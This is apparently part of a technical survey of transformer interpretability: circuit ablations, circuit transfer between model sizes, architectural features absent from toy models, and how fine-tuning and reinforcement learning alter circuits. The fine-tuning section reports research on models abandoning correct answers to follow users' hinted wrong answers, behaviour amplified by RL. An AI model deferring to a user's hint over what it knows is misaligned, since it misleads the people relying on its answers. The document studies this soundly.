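The number of ablations needed differs greatly between model families. For induction, Pythia-1.4B needed 22 and Qwen2.5-1.5B needed six. Qwen2.5-7B also needed six, although it has about five times as many parameters as Pythia-1.4B.

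Venkatesh counted the ablations needed to destroy a behaviour, whereas the Pythia study by Tigges and colleagues counted the components needed to keep it. A long circuit with one bottleneck needs many components to run, but a single ablation breaks it. Backup heads can also increase Venkatesh's count, so a high count may reflect compensation instead of a spread-out computation. Venkatesh's results therefore do not contradict the finding that circuits grow with model size.

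### Does attention design explain the difference?

Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training data, tokeniser and training recipe. For factual recall, he also prompted them differently, giving Pythia sentences to complete and Qwen2.5 questions to answer. He considers grouped-query attention the simplest explanation, but any of the other differences could contribute. Isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require training matched models with and without it.

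Head counts are also not directly comparable between models. In Venkatesh's experiments on the Qwen2.5 models, ablating a shared set of keys and values disables every query head that uses it. One ablation in Qwen2.5-1.5B can therefore remove six query heads, while one in Pythia removes a single head. In his list of the most important heads for indirect objects, the top five in Qwen2.5-1.5B are heads 6 to 10 of layer 0, which all belong to the same group. The top five in each of the other two Qwen2.5 models also share a group, so each top five is probably a single shared set counted five times.

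If each of the six ablations in Qwen2.5-1.5B removed a different group, together they removed 36 query heads, more than the 22 in Pythia-1.4B. They would also have removed a larger share of the model, six of 56 groups compared with 22 of 384 heads. The apparent concentration of induction in Qwen2.5-1.5B could then come entirely from counting groups in one model and individual heads in the other.

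Researchers can avoid this problem by zeroing the output of one query head while leaving the rest of its group intact, as *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) describes. The way an ablation is implemented can completely change which heads appear important. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares a correct ablation with a common faulty version, which acts only after the layer has mixed its heads' outputs. The two versions gave almost uncorrelated scores, and no head ranked among the five most important in both.

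The Qwen2.5 bottlenecks may also not be specific to the tasks tested. In the 1.5B and 7B models, the most important heads for both indirect objects and factual recall are in layer 0, the first attention layer. Everything later in the network depends on that layer's output, so removing a large part of it may damage general processing rather than reveal a circuit for names or facts. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a single shared set of keys and values makes up half of the layer's total.

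Venkatesh's control for indirect objects, removing a random head from a middle layer, did no harm, but it cannot rule out that removing the layer-0 heads damages the model generally. A better control would remove those same layer-0 heads and measure the effect on ordinary text prediction and unrelated tasks. The ablation made the two smaller Qwen2.5 models prefer the wrong name, whereas general damage might be expected to leave them undecided. But the wrong name is the one that appears twice, so a damaged model could easily favour it. The induction results are less open to this objection, because the heads with high induction scores in the 1.5B and 7B models are mostly in the middle layers.

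Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile:

- **Factual recall in Qwen2.5-0.5B.** The table in the paper gives one ablation, but the text gives eight in one place. Venkatesh reports an abrupt change between the 0.5B and 1.5B models, and only the figure of eight would make it a change in the number of ablations. The location of the damage does differ, since removing all attention in layer 0 lowered accuracy by 36% in the 0.5B model and by 97% in the 1.5B model.
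- **Factual recall in Pythia-6.9B.** The model needed 93 ablations on the facts that all three Pythia models knew, but only four on the full set of facts it knew itself. The choice of facts therefore changed the count far more than the choice of model did in some of the comparisons.
- **Induction in Pythia-160M.** Venkatesh found no working induction circuit, but Yin and Steinhardt found induction heads in every Pythia model they tested, down to 70 million parameters. His test sequences may not have suited this model.
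- **Induction in Qwen2.5-7B.** Six ablations were enough here, but when Bajaj and colleagues removed 25 induction heads from the instruction-tuned version, it could still copy lists of letters almost perfectly. Their prompts included ten demonstrations, which may have made the behaviour harder to break.

Venkatesh's results count against the assumption that circuits always become harder to break as models grow. Pythia-6.9B needed fewer ablations than Pythia-160M on both indirect objects and factual recall. The results do not establish that grouped-query attention makes circuits more concentrated.

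### Predicting a larger model's circuit from a smaller one

If circuits in small and large models correspond, it should be possible to predict one from the other. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried this with pairs of Llama-3 models and pairs of Qwen2.5 models. They started with a list $s$ of importance scores for every head and MLP in the smaller model. A learned matrix $W$ turns these into scores for the larger model, and a sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts each score into a number between 0 and 1:

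$$m = \sigma(sW), \qquad \tilde a_j = m_j\,a_j^{\text{clean}} + (1-m_j)\,a_j^{\text{corrupt}}.$$

Here $a_j^{\text{clean}}$ is the output of component $j$ on a normal prompt, and $a_j^{\text{corrupt}}$ is its output on a prompt with the relevant information changed, such as one with the two names' roles swapped. If $m_j$ is close to 1, the component keeps its normal output. Training adjusts $W$ so that the larger model still gives its normal predictions while as few components as possible keep their normal outputs. The larger model's circuit doesn't have to be known, but the larger model does have to be run many times during training.

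The researchers tested the predictions on six tasks, including indirect objects, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Their score measures how well the model's behaviour is preserved as they keep more of the highest-ranked components. An untrained matrix usually scores 0.25. The table gives the best score a prediction achieved on multiple-choice questions and the score from applying a standard method directly to the larger model. The last column, calculated from these rounded scores, shows the prediction's gain over the untrained matrix as a share of the direct method's gain.

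| Models | Untrained matrix | Predicted | Direct | Share of the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 105% |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 | 34% |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 | 6% |

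Prediction worked best from Llama-3 1B to 3B. Even when the matrix was trained without the task being tested, it averaged 0.44 across the six tasks, compared with 0.38 for the direct method. But the direct method did badly on this model, scoring 0.28 on indirect objects and between 0.25 and 0.26 on arithmetic, so it was not hard to beat.

Shao and colleagues conclude that transfer weakens as the gap between models grows. The multiple-choice scores only partly support this. The predicted circuits were about equally good for all three Llama-3 pairs, and the share fell mainly because the direct method worked much better on the 8B model. Predicting from 1B to 8B even worked slightly better than predicting from 3B to 8B. For Qwen2.5, the predictions were barely better than those from the untrained matrix, even though the models differed less in parameter count. Both families use grouped-query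 attention, so its presence does not explain why transfer worked better in Llama-3.

The successful predictions depended on the small model's circuit. For multiple-choice questions in the Llama-3 1B to 3B pair, scrambling the small model's scores lowered the result from 0.48 to 0.27. Matching layers by relative depth, without any training, scored 0.25 on every task. A component's relative depth in the small model is therefore not enough to find its counterpart in the larger one. The learned mapping does better, but it covers only individual heads and MLPs. A good prediction therefore identifies components that matter in the larger model but does not show that they connect in the same way or carry out the same steps.

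## Transformer parts that toy models leave out

Early toy transformers lacked several standard parts of production models, including grouped-query attention, MLPs (usually gated), normalisation before every layer and rotary position encoding. Many large open models now add mixture-of-experts layers or replace most of their attention with a mechanism that needs less compute. The attention-only models of Elhage and colleagues show what researchers can do when a model lacks these parts.

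### Paths through an attention-only model

Elhage and colleagues rewrote a one-layer attention-only model as a sum of separate paths from input tokens to output logits. Let $x_s$ be a vector that marks which token is at position $s$, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. $W_E$ is the embedding matrix, $W_U$ is the matrix that produces the logits, and $W_{OV}^h$ combines the value and output matrices of head $h$. The logits at position $t$ are

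$$\text{logits}_t = W_U W_E\,x_t + \sum_h \sum_{s \le t} A^h_{t,s}\,\big(W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\big)\,x_s.$$

The first term is the direct path, which runs from the current token to the output without passing through a head. It can only reflect which tokens tend to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each other term is a path from one token through one head to the output. The matrix in brackets has an entry for every pair of tokens, which gives how much attending to the first raises the logit of the second. The attention weight $A^h_{t,s}$ determines how much of this effect reaches position $t$.

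The attention weights depend on the tokens, through the queries and keys. Elhage and colleagues therefore imagine running the model twice, recording the attention patterns on the first run and holding them fixed on the second. With the patterns fixed, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, and each path's contribution doesn't depend on the other paths. A second table for each head describes how the tokens determine where the head attends.

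Researchers can find mistakes in these tables before seeing the model make them. A head that helps complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". One table links "keep" to "in" and "at", and the other links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", but neither covers all three words of a phrase. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights.

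MLPs prevent researchers from analyzing each path through a model separately. If two paths contribute 3 and −2 to the input of a ReLU neuron, the neuron outputs 1, but taken separately the paths would produce 3 and 0, which add up to 3. Researchers can still trace paths from the tokens to a neuron, and from a neuron to the logits, but they cannot follow one path through the neuron independently of the others. The toy account is still correct between MLPs, but it is incomplete for the whole model.

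### Layer normalisation

Normalisation rescales the residual stream each time a layer reads it. Elhage and colleagues trained their attention-only toy models with layer normalisation but left it out of their analysis. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the two common versions. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, while RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, only divides by the root mean square. Researchers can absorb everything except the division into the neighbouring weights.

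RMSNorm divides the residual stream by its root mean square, so each component's contribution depends on all the others. Suppose two components add (3, 0) and (0, 4) to the residual stream. Their sum is (3, 4), with a root mean square of $\sqrt{(9+16)/2} \approx 3.54$, so after RMSNorm the first component contributes 3/3.54, or about 0.85. If a researcher removes the second component, the root mean square falls to 2.12 and the first component contributes about 1.41. The researcher might conclude that the first component was compensating for the loss of the second, even though its output has not changed.

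In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed this step from all four sizes of GPT-2 to find out how much language models need it. Removing every instance at once ruined the model, so they removed them one by one, each time replacing the changing scale with a fixed average and briefly fine-tuning the model before continuing. The table gives the loss, in nats on held-out web text, for the resulting models and for controls that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept their normalisation.

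| Model | Original | Control | Without normalisation | Cost compared with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

Removing normalisation increases the loss only slightly on this text, but GPT-2 XL without normalisation failed badly on a few sequences from The Pile, a broader collection. Its average loss there was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, though the median losses were close (1.09 and 1.01). When the researchers excluded sequences with tokens that never occurred in the fine-tuning text, such as control characters, the increase in loss was again only 0.025.

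Direct logit attribution estimates a component's direct effect on a logit by multiplying the component's output by the output matrix, using the normalisation scale recorded in the normal run. In the example above, it would predict that the first component still contributes 0.85 after the second is removed. For the heads of the original GPT-2 Small, the method's average error was 49% of the average size of the true effects, compared with zero when normalisation was removed.

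Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the results of activation patching. Researchers had suspected that normalisation was a major source of its errors, but removing normalisation did not make it more accurate on indirect-object sentences. Baroni and colleagues conclude that other nonlinear parts of the transformer probably cause the errors.

For most components, normalisation only makes a toy explanation harder to verify, because it changes the size of a contribution but not its direction. An exception is a small group of "confidence neurons" in the last MLP. They affect all the logits about equally, so an analysis that ignored normalisation would miss what they do. They lengthen the residual vector, as (0, 4) did above, so normalisation shrinks the other contributions and the model becomes less certain. In GPT-2 Medium, ablating any of three such neurons raised the loss, but doing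 so in the version without normalisation made no difference.

### Gated MLPs

An ordinary MLP neuron adds up its weighted inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the total. Llama, Qwen and many other current models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron computes two totals and multiplies them. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, give the usual version, called SwiGLU. For neuron $j$ it is

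$$n_j = \mathrm{Swish}(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $x$ is the normalised residual stream and $g_j$ and $u_j$ are two lists of learned weights. Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the first total acts as a gate on the second.

Multiplication lets a single neuron distinguish combinations of signals that an ordinary neuron cannot. An ordinary neuron that weights two signals equally gives the same output for 3 and 2 as for 4 and 1, because both pairs add up to 5. A gated neuron that uses the first signal as its gate outputs about 5.7 for the first pair and 3.9 for the second. For 3 and −2, it outputs about −5.7.

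Whether a model's MLPs are gated could affect which algorithm it learns. The clock algorithm for modular addition depends on multiplication, while the pizza algorithm does not. A toy model with ReLU neurons might therefore be more likely than a gated model to learn the pizza algorithm. To test this, researchers would have to train the same toy model with both kinds of MLP.

A toy-style description of a gated neuron is also incomplete, because it covers only the pattern that opens the gate. The other total sets the sign and much of the size of the output. Gating makes paths harder to trace too. If two paths contribute $a_1$ and $a_2$ to the gate, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ to the other total, the product includes terms like $a_1 b_2$, which belong to neither path alone.

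### Rotary positions

Attention needs some information about word order, and models supply it in different ways. GPT-2 adds a vector for each position to the token's embedding, so the position is present in the residual stream. The toys of Elhage and colleagues added position vectors only when computing queries and keys. Llama, Qwen and Pythia use rotary encoding, which turns pairs of numbers in each query and key through an angle proportional to the token's position. For one pair of numbers, the score between a query $q$ at position $t$ and a key $k$ at position $s$ is

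$$\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert \cos\big((t-s)\,\theta + \phi\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the rotation per token and $\phi$ is the angle from $k$ to $q$ before the rotation. Only the distance $t-s$ matters, not the positions themselves.

A previous-token head can learn a $\phi$ that makes the score highest at a distance of 1. If $\theta$ is 30° and $\phi$ is −30°, the cosine is 1 for the previous token. But it is still 0.87 for the current token and the token two places back, and it reaches 1 again 13 tokens back. So the head has to combine pairs that rotate at different speeds to single out one position, much as the addition toy combined several circles to single out one answer.

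Heads that attend to the previous token appear with all these position encodings, so the toy model's explanation of what they do still applies, but it is harder to check from the weights. In the attention-only toy model, one table shows how well any two tokens match, and position is handled separately. With rotary encoding, the match also depends on the distance between the tokens, so a head has a different table for each distance. The tables that describe what a head copies stay the same, because rotary encoding does not change the values.

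Rotary encoding matters more for the second induction algorithm, which passes along a token's position instead of its identity. This algorithm needs position information in the residual stream. GPT-2 has it there from the start, but a rotary model would first have to compute it. An account of GPT-2's induction heads that relies on this algorithm could therefore be wrong for Llama. In this respect, the attention-only toy models are closer to Llama than GPT-2 is.

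### Attention sinks and very large activations

Softmax makes a head's attention weights add up to 1, so a head must attend to something even when no token is relevant. In trained language models, this is often the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call this an attention sink. Baroni and colleagues found that 55.3% of the heads in their original GPT-2 model gave at least 30% of their attention to the first token.

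The first token's residual vector also grows very large. In GPT-2 Medium, its length jumped from about 500 to 3,600 in one attention layer, close to ten times the length at other positions. In the version without normalisation, its length stayed between about 300 and 500, but 45.3% of heads still met the criterion for a sink. Large vectors may strengthen sinks, but sinks evidently formed in these heads without them.

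Toy models often lack sinks, perhaps partly because they have few layers. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that heads focused on the first token are widespread in language models with more than about 100 million parameters, but never appear in the first two layers at any sampled checkpoint. Those are the only layers a two-layer toy has. This evidence is only suggestive, since the first two layers of a deep model need not behave like a complete two-layer model. For the regression toy, a more basic reason is that its linear attention has no softmax, so a head can output almost nothing without a sink.

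Sinks can mislead researchers. A head that puts 90% of its attention on the first token may be moving almost no information, so its attention pattern is a poor guide to its effect. Ablating the layer that creates the very large vector can disrupt many later heads at once, which would make that layer seem essential to whatever task the researcher is studying.

The first token's large activations also distort averages. If its vector has length 3,600 and a researcher averages over all ten positions of a short prompt, it adds a vector of length 360 to the average, about as long as a normal token's vector. Replacing activations with this average puts a tenth of the first token's vector at every position. Researchers can avoid this by leaving the first token out of the average or computing a separate average for each position.

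Heads can also matter before their attention patterns suggest it. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (Xu, 2026) ablated groups of heads at successive checkpoints of two models with about a billion parameters. Removing the heads that would later focus on the first token already harmed the model about two billion training tokens before that focus appeared. At one checkpoint, previous-token heads had a sharp attention pattern, but removing them had no detectable effect. Sinks make evidence from attention patterns and ablation harder to interpret, though they do not usually make the toy account of another circuit wrong.

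### Mixture-of-experts layers

In a mixture-of-experts layer, a router chooses which of the alternative MLPs, called experts, will process each token. If $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i$ is the weight the router gives it, the layer computes

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{chosen}} g_i\,E_i(x).$$

In a mixture-of-experts layer, the MLP weights that act on a token depend on the token and its context. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, uses eight of 256 experts for each token in each of these layers. Standard toy models use the same MLP weights for every token.

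Expert routing complicates interventions, because changing one component can cause later layers to choose different experts. In *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced up to three chosen experts in Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. They compared the resulting change in the gap between two answers' logits with a prediction from gradients and second derivatives. The average error was 0.055 logits for Qwen and 0.12 for Gemma. When they made later layers keep their original experts, the errors fell to 0.0002 and 0.0014, even though the replacements still had more than 90% of their usual effect on average.

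Nearly all of the prediction error therefore came from experts switching. Taking twenty derivative samples instead of five hardly helped, because a switch can make the answer jump in a way that local slopes do not predict. Xu and colleagues also built a predictor that allows for switches, which reduced the error by 22 to 63% but currently takes more computation than running the interventions directly. Fixing the experts serves much the same purpose as fixing the attention patterns in the one-layer toy, and it also leaves out how the model makes its choices. An ablation with the experts free to change measures the combined effect of losing the component and switching experts.

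One toy finding does seem to carry over to mixture-of-experts language models. Herbst and colleagues cite a toy study in which superposition decreased as each token used a smaller share of the experts. They looked for the same trend in 12 language models by testing how well they could identify each of 58 concepts, including parts of speech and types of code, from a few neurons. One neuron from an expert was often nearly enough, while one from an ordinary MLP gave much worse results. OLMoE, which uses about one billion of its seven billion parameters on each token, did better than the ordinary OLMo-7B. Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts at a time, did worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%.

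This comparison probably favours the experts somewhat. For each concept, the researchers picked the best expert and tested it only on the tokens that reached it, so the router had already partly sorted them. Mixtral and Qwen3 also differ in ways other than the share of experts they use. The trend matches the toy model, but a proper test would train the same model with different amounts of routing.

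An expert with clean neurons may still have more than one job. Herbst and colleagues describe experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) found more mixed roles in the open models gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE. They used sparse autoencoders to find the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose each expert, then sorted all the features into about 50 groups by meaning. The 20 features for an expert with one broad subject should fall in one group, while 20 random features would cover about 16.6. On average, each expert's features covered 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE.

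Lasy and colleagues measure when the router chooses an expert, but Herbst and colleagues label an expert from cases where its output has a large effect, because a chosen expert may contribute very little. Sorting features by meaning can separate inputs that need the same operation, such as closing a bracket in two unrelated kinds of text. The results rule out a simple division with one expert for medicine and another for mathematics, but they leave open whether most experts perform one operation or several. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), manual inspection of preliminary graphs for a handful of prompts in two Qwen models suggests that a feature often involves a few neurons within a single expert.

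Routing may also affect how researchers find attention circuits. In the study of first-token heads above, Xu also grouped heads that tended to focus on the same inputs. In the two ordinary models, removing such a group did more damage than removing random heads. In OLMoE, removing the group improved the model's predictions, even though the statistical pattern used to identify it was well above chance. Because OLMoE was the only mixture-of-experts model tested, this does not show that routing was the cause. The clearer problem is that a toy model's account of an MLP is incomplete for mixture-of-experts models, because the toy has no step that chooses between experts.

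### Hybrids with linear attention

To avoid storing keys and values for every earlier token in every layer, hybrid models such as Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 keep a few ordinary attention layers and replace the rest with linear attention or similar recurrent layers, which compress the earlier text into a memory of fixed size. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) gives the update for one such layer, Mamba-2, as

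$$S_t = \gamma_t\,S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t\,q_t.$$

The layer multiplies its old memory $S_{t-1}$ by a factor $\gamma_t$, adds the new token's value and key, and reads the result with a query. When $\gamma_t = 1$, this is the linear attention used in the regression toy, so a component that once looked like a simplification is now common in large models. But the memory cannot hold every detail of a long text. The same study found that the share of ordinary attention layers mainly affects recall of earlier details and has little effect on overall loss.

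Two circuit studies from late 2026 show how ordinary attention and linear-attention layers divide the work in hybrid models. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave hybrids a list of eight key-value pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, layer 19, an ordinary attention layer, looks up the value. The three linear-attention layers just before it build the query it uses to find the right entry.

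Ablating the attention outputs of those three layers reduced layer 19's attention to the right entry from 0.83 to 0.06, but accuracy stayed at 100% because later attention layers recovered the answer. When the researchers instead patched in the three layers' output at the last token from a prompt about another key, the model gave that key's value 99% of the time. Someone relying on accuracy after ablation would have dismissed the layers that normally determine the answer.

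The first linear-attention layers create the opposite risk. Removing them brought accuracy close to zero, but replacing them with a linear map applied to each token separately restored it completely. For this task, the layers only need to pass on which token is present. They must also have other functions, because the replacement made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text.

Query building transfers between architectures. Zeng and colleagues replaced the query-building layers of Granite-4.0-1B with those of Qwen3.5-0.8B, which use a different kind of linear attention. They fitted linear maps to translate between the two models' activations but left both models' weights unchanged. Accuracy was 92%, compared with 1% when they simply removed Granite's layers and 24% when they used a linear map alone. This is unusually strong evidence of a shared computation, because one model's component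 worked in place of the other's. Results were mixed for the larger pair. Accuracy was 94% with Qwen3.5-9B's layers in Granite-4.0-7B, but only 46% with the reverse replacement, compared with 75% for the intact model.

Model size also matters. In the four Qwen3.5 models with up to nine billion parameters, one group of layers usually controlled the answer. In the two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, redirecting the answer required changing several groups together, each of which guided different attention layers. Removing all these groups left accuracy at 100% in the 27B model but reduced it to 34% in the 35B mixture-of-experts model, so size alone does not predict how much a model depends on them.

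In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) studied two-step questions. For example, if the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the office, the model has to identify Alice before it can locate the ball. The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token into a second prompt, in which Alice was in the garden. In the hybrid Nemotron-H, a copy taken just before the last attention layer made the model favour "garden", so it carried "Alice" as a key still to be looked up. A copy taken just after that layer made the model favour "office", the answer from the first prompt. Attention layers were four of the model's 28 layers that move information between tokens, but they accounted for 95% of the change from key to answer.

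The toy account of induction is therefore incomplete for hybrids. Attention still does the matching and copying, but recurrent layers can do much of the computation that prepares the query. Some hybrids also retrieve information without ordinary attention. When Kale and colleagues wrote a different fact into the memory of the recurrent layers after the last attention layer, the odds of the corresponding answer rose by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7 in some models, but three of the seven models they tested showed no such effect.

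Small hybrids may retrieve information in other ways too. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) sorted models' answers by three known retrieval mechanisms, and nearly half of the answers from RecurrentGemma 2B and Granite-4.0-H 1B fitted none of them. Granite's attention layers have no position encoding, but Qwen3.5 4B, which uses rotary position encoding, behaved like ordinary rotary models. The mismatch could come from the architecture, the models' small size or a mechanism that researchers have not yet described.

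## How fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change circuits

Even a toy transformer with all the standard parts has a different training history from a production model. Researchers usually train a toy model once, on one objective. Developers pretrain a language model on text and then train it several more times, with a different objective each time. A circuit in the pretrained model may have changed or lost its role by the time developers release the model.

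### What each stage rewards

Pretraining trains a model to give high probability to the next token in its training text. Supervised fine-tuning keeps this objective but applies it to example responses, such as good answers to users' questions. When another model, usually a stronger one, wrote the examples, researchers call this distillation. Preference tuning uses pairs of responses to the same prompt. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the better response more probable relative to the worse one.

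In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and the developer rewards the results. For tasks with checkable answers, such as maths problems, the reward can simply be 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A popular algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to each question and gives answer $i$ the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

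where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\bar r$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes every token of the right answers more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. No step of the reasoning gets a reward of its own, whereas supervised fine-tuning specifies every token.

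### Tracking objects in boxes

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions. Each prompt listed the contents of seven boxes and ended with an unfinished sentence about one of them, as in "The apple is in Box F, the key is in Box Q, … Box F contains the". Guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time. Simple induction does not help, because the first "Box F" is followed by a comma rather than by "apple".

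The researchers used path patching to find the heads that mattered in the original Llama-7B, then dropped those that contributed little. This left 72 of the model's 1,024 heads, in four groups that work in sequence. At the first mention of "F", structure readers collect information from that part of the list. At the "F" in the question, position detectors use that information to compute the right object's position in the list. Position transmitters carry the position to the last token, where value fetchers use it to attend to "apple" and copy that word.

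Patching showed that the middle two groups pass on a position rather than the name of the box or object. When the researchers copied these groups' outputs from a prompt about the third box into a prompt about the first box of a different list, the model tended to name the third object in the new list.

To test whether the fine-tuned models used the same circuit, the researchers kept the same 72 heads in each model and replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages. They left the MLPs intact.

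| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, small added matrices only | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored 1% or less. In both arithmetic models, the old circuit alone scored higher than the whole original model, so fine-tuning had improved the circuit. But the shares in the last column include what Llama could already do. Arithmetic training raised accuracy by 16 points, and the 72 heads alone account for only six or seven of those points.

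The rest seems to come from additional heads that perform the same functions. When Prakash and colleagues searched the two models fine-tuned on arithmetic from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included most of the original ones. The heads in each group had the same function as before.

They also patched between models, running Llama and a fine-tuned version on the same prompt and copying head outputs from the fine-tuned model into Llama. Copying the value fetchers' outputs was enough to raise Llama's accuracy to the fine-tuned model's, and copying the position transmitters' outputs also helped considerably. Because the value fetchers come last, their outputs include any earlier improvements, so this test cannot show that the value fetchers changed most. It does show that the two models still encode the information in compatible ways, since Llama could use the fine-tuned model's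 activations.

*How Does Fine-Tuning Affect Your Model?* had reached a similar conclusion in synthetic settings, where fine-tuning rarely altered a model's underlying capabilities. Neither this toy result nor the Llama result involved reinforcement learning.

### One circuit through several stages

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, followed a circuit through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning in Tulu-3 and OLMo-2, two open model families with public checkpoints from each stage. They studied cases where a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly but switches to a wrong option when the prompt hints at it, such as when the user suggests the answer is B. In three of five models, replacing the outputs of eight attention heads with their outputs on the prompt without the hint reversed 69 to 92% of these switches, across four kinds of hint.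 Doing the same with random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

Pretrained models rarely abandon right answers to follow hints in chat format, but this doesn't show that later training creates the weakness. Most of the pretrained models could hardly answer questions in that format, so they had few right answers to abandon. Given the same questions as plain text, the models often followed the hints. Fine-tuning pretrained Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained hints, made it follow hints in chat format at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples.

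Copying the pretrained model's query and output weights for these heads into the finished model barely changed how often it switched. This suggests later training did not build the behaviour into those weights, though the heads still received input from fine-tuned layers.

Reinforcement learning then made hints more influential in 12 of 13 comparisons with the preceding DPO checkpoint. To find out why, Gupta and colleagues ran each checkpoint with the other's attention patterns in six middle layers. In Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, this moved the effect of a suggested answer 61 to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level, in both directions. Some random sets of layers in Tulu moved the effect about as far, but those sets contained the layer with the circuit's main output head. The researchers then tested 20 random sets in each model that excluded the circuit's own layers, and all of them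 moved the effect less than 30% of the way. Much of the change therefore lies in the layers that feed the circuit. The circuit plays only a modest part in free-form answers, so these results may not extend to ordinary conversation.

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, found similar stability when they trained models to rely on a supplied text over memorised facts that contradicted it. On one test, DPO raised the rate at which Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct followed the text from 58.6% to 96.4%. Of the model's 336 heads, seven of the eight most important were the same before and after training. None of the eight were among the most important heads for a control task that required recalling facts. The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so this study does not show that the heads formed during pretraining.

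Overlap between circuits is hard to interpret without knowing how much to expect by chance. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct kept 72.5% of the heads in its original circuit after reinforcement learning on science questions, compared with 59.0% after supervised fine-tuning. But the original circuit contained 51.6% of the model's heads. Two unrelated circuits of that size would share about half their heads, so 59% is only slightly more than chance. An overlap of seven out of eight heads, when fewer than one would be expected by chance, is much stronger evidence of reuse.

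### Do reasoning models develop new mechanisms?

Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering, using reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, distillation from another reasoning model, or both. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) argue that this training makes new, specialised attention heads emerge. After distillation, about two thirds of the heads in the base model's circuits were still active, along with many new ones. Supervised fine-tuning also added many heads, most of which stayed active. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, added only a few at a time, and these appeared and disappeared as the reward fluctuated.

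Their ablations give mixed support for the importance of these heads. Removing some of them from a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its score on the 2024 AIME, a 30-question maths competition, from 30.0 to 26.6%, a difference of one question. Removing some from the 7-billion-parameter version raised its score from 40.0 to 53.3%. Removing about ten heads that emerged in supervised fine-tuning brought scores close to zero. But removing heads for trivia questions from the distilled 1.5B model had the same effect, so a collapse may reflect general damage to the model.

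In this study, a head counts as "new" if it enters the circuit, which contains only the highest-ranked connections. A head that already did a little of the work could therefore count as new after a modest increase in its contribution. Prakash and colleagues also found many extra heads after fine-tuning, but when they tested those heads, they found that they did the same work the circuit had done before.

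In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning models reuse mechanisms already present in base models by trying to make base models reason without retraining them. They built hybrids in which the base model writes the text. When the reasoning model would choose a different next token, the hybrid adds a vector to the base model's activations to prompt a particular kind of step, such as checking a result or backtracking. The hybrid uses the reasoning model's activations to select this vector from a set of 5 to 15.

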